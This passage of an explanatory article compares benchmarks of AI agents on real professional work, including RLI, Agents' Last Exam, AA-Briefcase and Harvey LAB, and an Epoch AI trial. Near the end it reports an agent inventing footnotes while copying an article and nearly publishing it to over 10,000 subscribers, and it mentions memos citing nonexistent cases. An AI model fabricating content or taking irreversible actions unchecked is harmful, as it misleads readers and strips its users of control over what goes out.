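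GPT-5.5 scored 79 points lower on RLI than on GDPval, where it matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons. Most of that gap probably comes from the projects themselves. Both tests compare a model's work with a professional's, so strict rubrics can't explain it. RLI's graders apply a somewhat tougher standard, though, because a client must also find the work acceptable.

### Pictures, sound and the wrong tools

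RLI projects take people longer than GDPval tasks do, but length doesn't seem to be what makes them hard. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that the models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or even slightly better. The models still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but in minutes they can finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

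Length could still matter within one kind of work. For example, a two-minute animation could be harder for an agent than a ten-second one. The best model had only 38 successes, so a moderate effect would also be hard to detect.

The early failures suggest that the type of output matters more. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 46% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 36%, corrupted files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. In another project, a house looked different from one 3D view to the next. Agents did better on sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

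Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and web development. An agent can check a spreadsheet total with one line of code, but to check an animation, it has to watch the movement and hear whether the sound fits.

An agent with the right software can still fail if it can't use it well. In the original tests, GPT-5 matched freelancers' work on four projects when it worked from a command line and on only two when it could operate a graphical desktop. That difference is too small to mean much, but having the desktop clearly wasn't enough for it to do well. Later, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a realistic picture of it. It made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed.

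A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that was supposed to do so, and adjusted it until its average score for four older models agreed with the human graders'. On newer models, it was far too generous:

| Model | Human graders | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still did well at ranking the models. Its errors are a reason to distrust the absolute scores a judge model gives visual work, but they matter less for the narrow criteria in APEX-Agents.

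RLI also leaves out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client. Brand and Burnham point out that its tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score wouldn't mean that agents could take over a freelancer's whole job.

### Fifty-five fields with automatic checks

Human grading is slow and expensive. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) also uses real projects but replaces most of the human grading with software. The team, led by the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 experts to collect 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. By the team's count, GDPval covers 16 of those fields and RLI covers 14.

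Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Each needed a result that a program could check against a reference. Sun and colleagues would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a program can play both versions with the same moves and compare what happens, but they would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody can define the correct game.

This makes the grading more reliable but changes what the test measures. Copying a game takes technical skill, but designing one also takes judgment about what players will enjoy, which a test with only checkable results will tend to leave out.

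Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to score any points. If it writes instructions for a metal-cutting machine, for example, the grading program first checks whether the cutting tool would collide with anything. If it would, the agent scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how accurately the machine would cut the part.

In June 2026, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best overall result. It passed 24.0% of the 152 public tasks, by coincidence the same share as the best model on APEX-Agents in January:

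| Difficulty level | Tasks | Passed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0.0% | 11.2% |

No agent passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks. Sun and colleagues chose these tasks because most agents had failed them completely, so the near-zero scores partly reflect that choice.

Sun and colleagues also found that in about three-quarters of its failures, Claude Opus 4.7 had misunderstood the task or chosen a poor approach. They conclude that agents mainly lack specialist knowledge, not the ability to carry out a plan.

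The way agents used software fits this explanation. A graphical program is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents often avoided it and wrote their own scripts. An engineer who had never used the standard design program might do the same. An agent might also know the right program but avoid it because of trouble using a mouse and screenshots.

Gemini 4 Carbon now ranks first on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, passing 45.9% of tasks with a mean score of 77.4%. Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 follow, each passing 43.4%. This version has only 122 public tasks, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

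Some of the rise from 24.0% may also come from the new selection of tasks. Opus 5.5 scored 38.2% on the earlier version, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2%, compared with 42.6% now. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed, with 30.6% on the earlier tasks, according to Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), and 30.3% on the current ones. The best score on the earlier version rose by about 14 points, from 24.0% to 38.2%, which is a safer estimate of progress than the 22-point rise to 45.9%.

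### Projects with a history

AA-Briefcase comes closer to the messiness of APEX-Agents. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes 91 tasks across four simulated business projects, each lasting several weeks. People who had worked at companies such as Google and McKinsey spent months developing them. The projects contain nearly 2,000 source files, and their mail and chat exports include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the sources contradict each other.

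In APEX-Agents, tasks in the same world share files but don't build on each other. In AA-Briefcase, later tasks build on earlier ones. For example, an agent might prepare a financial model in week two and a board presentation based on it in week three. In a real project, a mistake in the financial model would end up in the presentation.

The benchmark doesn't test this, however. Artificial Analysis runs every task separately and, where a later task depends on earlier work, can give every agent the same standard version of that work. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it also means that an agent's mistakes in one task don't carry over to later ones.

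Carrying mistakes forward could have a large effect. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of producing usable work each week, and each week's work depends on the previous week's. It would get through six weeks without a failure only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If it received correct files at the start of every week, it would still score 80%.

The projects last weeks only in their fictional scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per task. Artificial Analysis allows up to 500 turns, but models that took more turns didn't consistently do better.

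Judge models grade each task against a list of pass-or-fail checks. They also compare two models' submissions for the quality of their analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis combines the results into one Elo rating.

At launch in June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, or about three out of 91. On 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria. Weaker models often missed relevant files or submitted unusable work. Stronger models more often produced a reasonable deliverable that left out a requirement from the request or the source files. Models at every level made analysis and formatting mistakes.

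The results also suggest how much the messy files matter. Among the strongest group of models, the pass rate was about 55% for checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% for checks that needed five or more files. Having to find and combine information may therefore have lowered their pass rate by around 15 points, though the effect could be smaller because checks that draw on many files may be harder in other ways too. The models still failed almost half of the checks that required no searching.

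The best models often looked at their work before submitting it. Fable 5 inspected images of its files 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 did so 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever did. This fits OpenAI's earlier experiment, in which GPT-5 did better after a longer prompt told it to check its files. But Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 are strong models in general, so this habit may explain only a small part of their lead.

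As with APEX-Agents, there is no human score to compare with the 3%. The Elo scale doesn't provide a human baseline either, because Artificial Analysis defines it by setting GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning at 1,000 points.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* now ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1,811, ahead of Opus 5.5 (1,796) and Fable 5.2 (1,781). Fable 5, the leader in June, is no longer in the top 15. The best models have clearly improved, but Elo ratings can't be converted into a share of completed tasks, so they don't show how far the 3% has risen.

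Models rank differently on AA-Briefcase than on APEX-Agents, where Google leads. Anthropic has the first six places on AA-Briefcase, with each effort setting listed separately. Gemini 4 Neon, which has the best consulting score on APEX-Agents, is eighth. A high score on short answers from a project folder evidently doesn't reliably predict which model will write the best report from one.

### Finished legal documents

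Harvey LAB is a closer comparison to APEX-Agents because both cover legal work. Attorneys wrote Harvey LAB's tasks, which span 24 areas of law. The tasks require finished documents, including redlines, which are contracts with proposed changes marked.

Mercor lists Gemini 4 Argon first at 27.4% and gives Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 23.0%. The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error are about five points either way, and five points separate first place from fifth. A test on all 1,749 tasks would normally have a margin of only about two points, so Mercor may have tested the models on a smaller sample.

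Argon passes 76.7% of the law tasks on APEX-Agents, so the change of profession can't explain the 49-point gap. Three other differences might.

Having to produce a document probably explains some of the 49-point difference. In January, leading agents' pass rates on APEX-Agents were five to seven points lower on tasks that required a file. That effect is much smaller, but some of those tasks required only a small edit, and an agent has far more chances to make a mistake in a long memo.

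**Rubric length** could have a much larger effect. If a law task on APEX-Agents has four criteria, a 76.7% pass rate corresponds to a 94% chance of meeting each one, assuming the chances are independent. At the same 94%, a model would pass only about 27% of tasks with 20 criteria, which is almost exactly Argon's score on Harvey LAB. In practice, a model that meets one criterion is more likely to meet the others in the same task, so it would take more than 20 criteria to lower the score that far. Rubrics that long are plausible for a finished document, since those in the first version of APEX-v1 averaged 29 criteria.

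**Difficulty** is the hardest to separate from the other two. Snorkel AI lists Argon at 46.0% on SnorkelLegal, another test of legal work, which is lower than its score on APEX-Agents. But SnorkelLegal has its own tasks and graders, so the lower score could also come from stricter grading.

Mean scores would help explain Argon's low pass rate on Harvey LAB. If Argon met 94% of the criteria, the low pass rate would come mainly from the length of the rubrics, whereas a mean of only 60% would imply that the legal work itself is much harder for it. Rubric length seems the best single explanation, but the pass rates alone can't confirm it.

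The contrast is similar in finance. GPT-6 Astra leads MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, but it passed only 15.8% of the 101 tasks. On APEX-Agents, it passed 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts. A banker may therefore find the agent much more useful for getting one figure from an existing financial model than for building a new one.

A memo could meet every criterion in a long rubric and still cite a court case that doesn't exist. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of Harvey LAB on 120 private tasks and checks the documents for such fabrications. A document with a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

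### Three tasks from one job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a much less formal test. In February, a staff member at the research group gave agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt. An attempt succeeded if it produced something the author would use.

The first task was to rebuild a website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had access to the research paper and the original site. It quickly made a working website, but many of the site's predictions were wrong and it lacked a feature for comparing settings. The author estimated that the task would take a person several days.

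For the second task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about a survey of AI forecasts. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. The author then gave it around 40 comments over two rounds, which is more help than agents get in any of the benchmarks above. Claude fixed some problems but introduced others, and the author preferred to start from scratch.

The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This mostly routine work takes the author about two hours. Claude struggled even to copy the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, transferred the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the publish button, and a click would have sent the faulty article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

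The routine task went worst, which agrees with RLI's finding that how long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for agents. The trial also includes a colleague's feedback and the risk of an irreversible action, two parts of ordinary work that the benchmarks leave out.

But three failures are too few to show how often agents fail. An agent that could do 60% of such tasks would still fail three in a row about 6% of the time. The author had also chosen tasks that should be relatively difficult for AI, and was the only judge of whether the results were good enough. Another person might have kept Claude's article and corrected it. Spending more time on the instructions might also have helped. The agents are now several generations old.

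The author at least made checkable forecasts, giving agents a 10% chance of completing the website task by the end of 2026, 5% for the article and 10% for publishing it. Rerunning the three tasks with current agents would take an afternoon.
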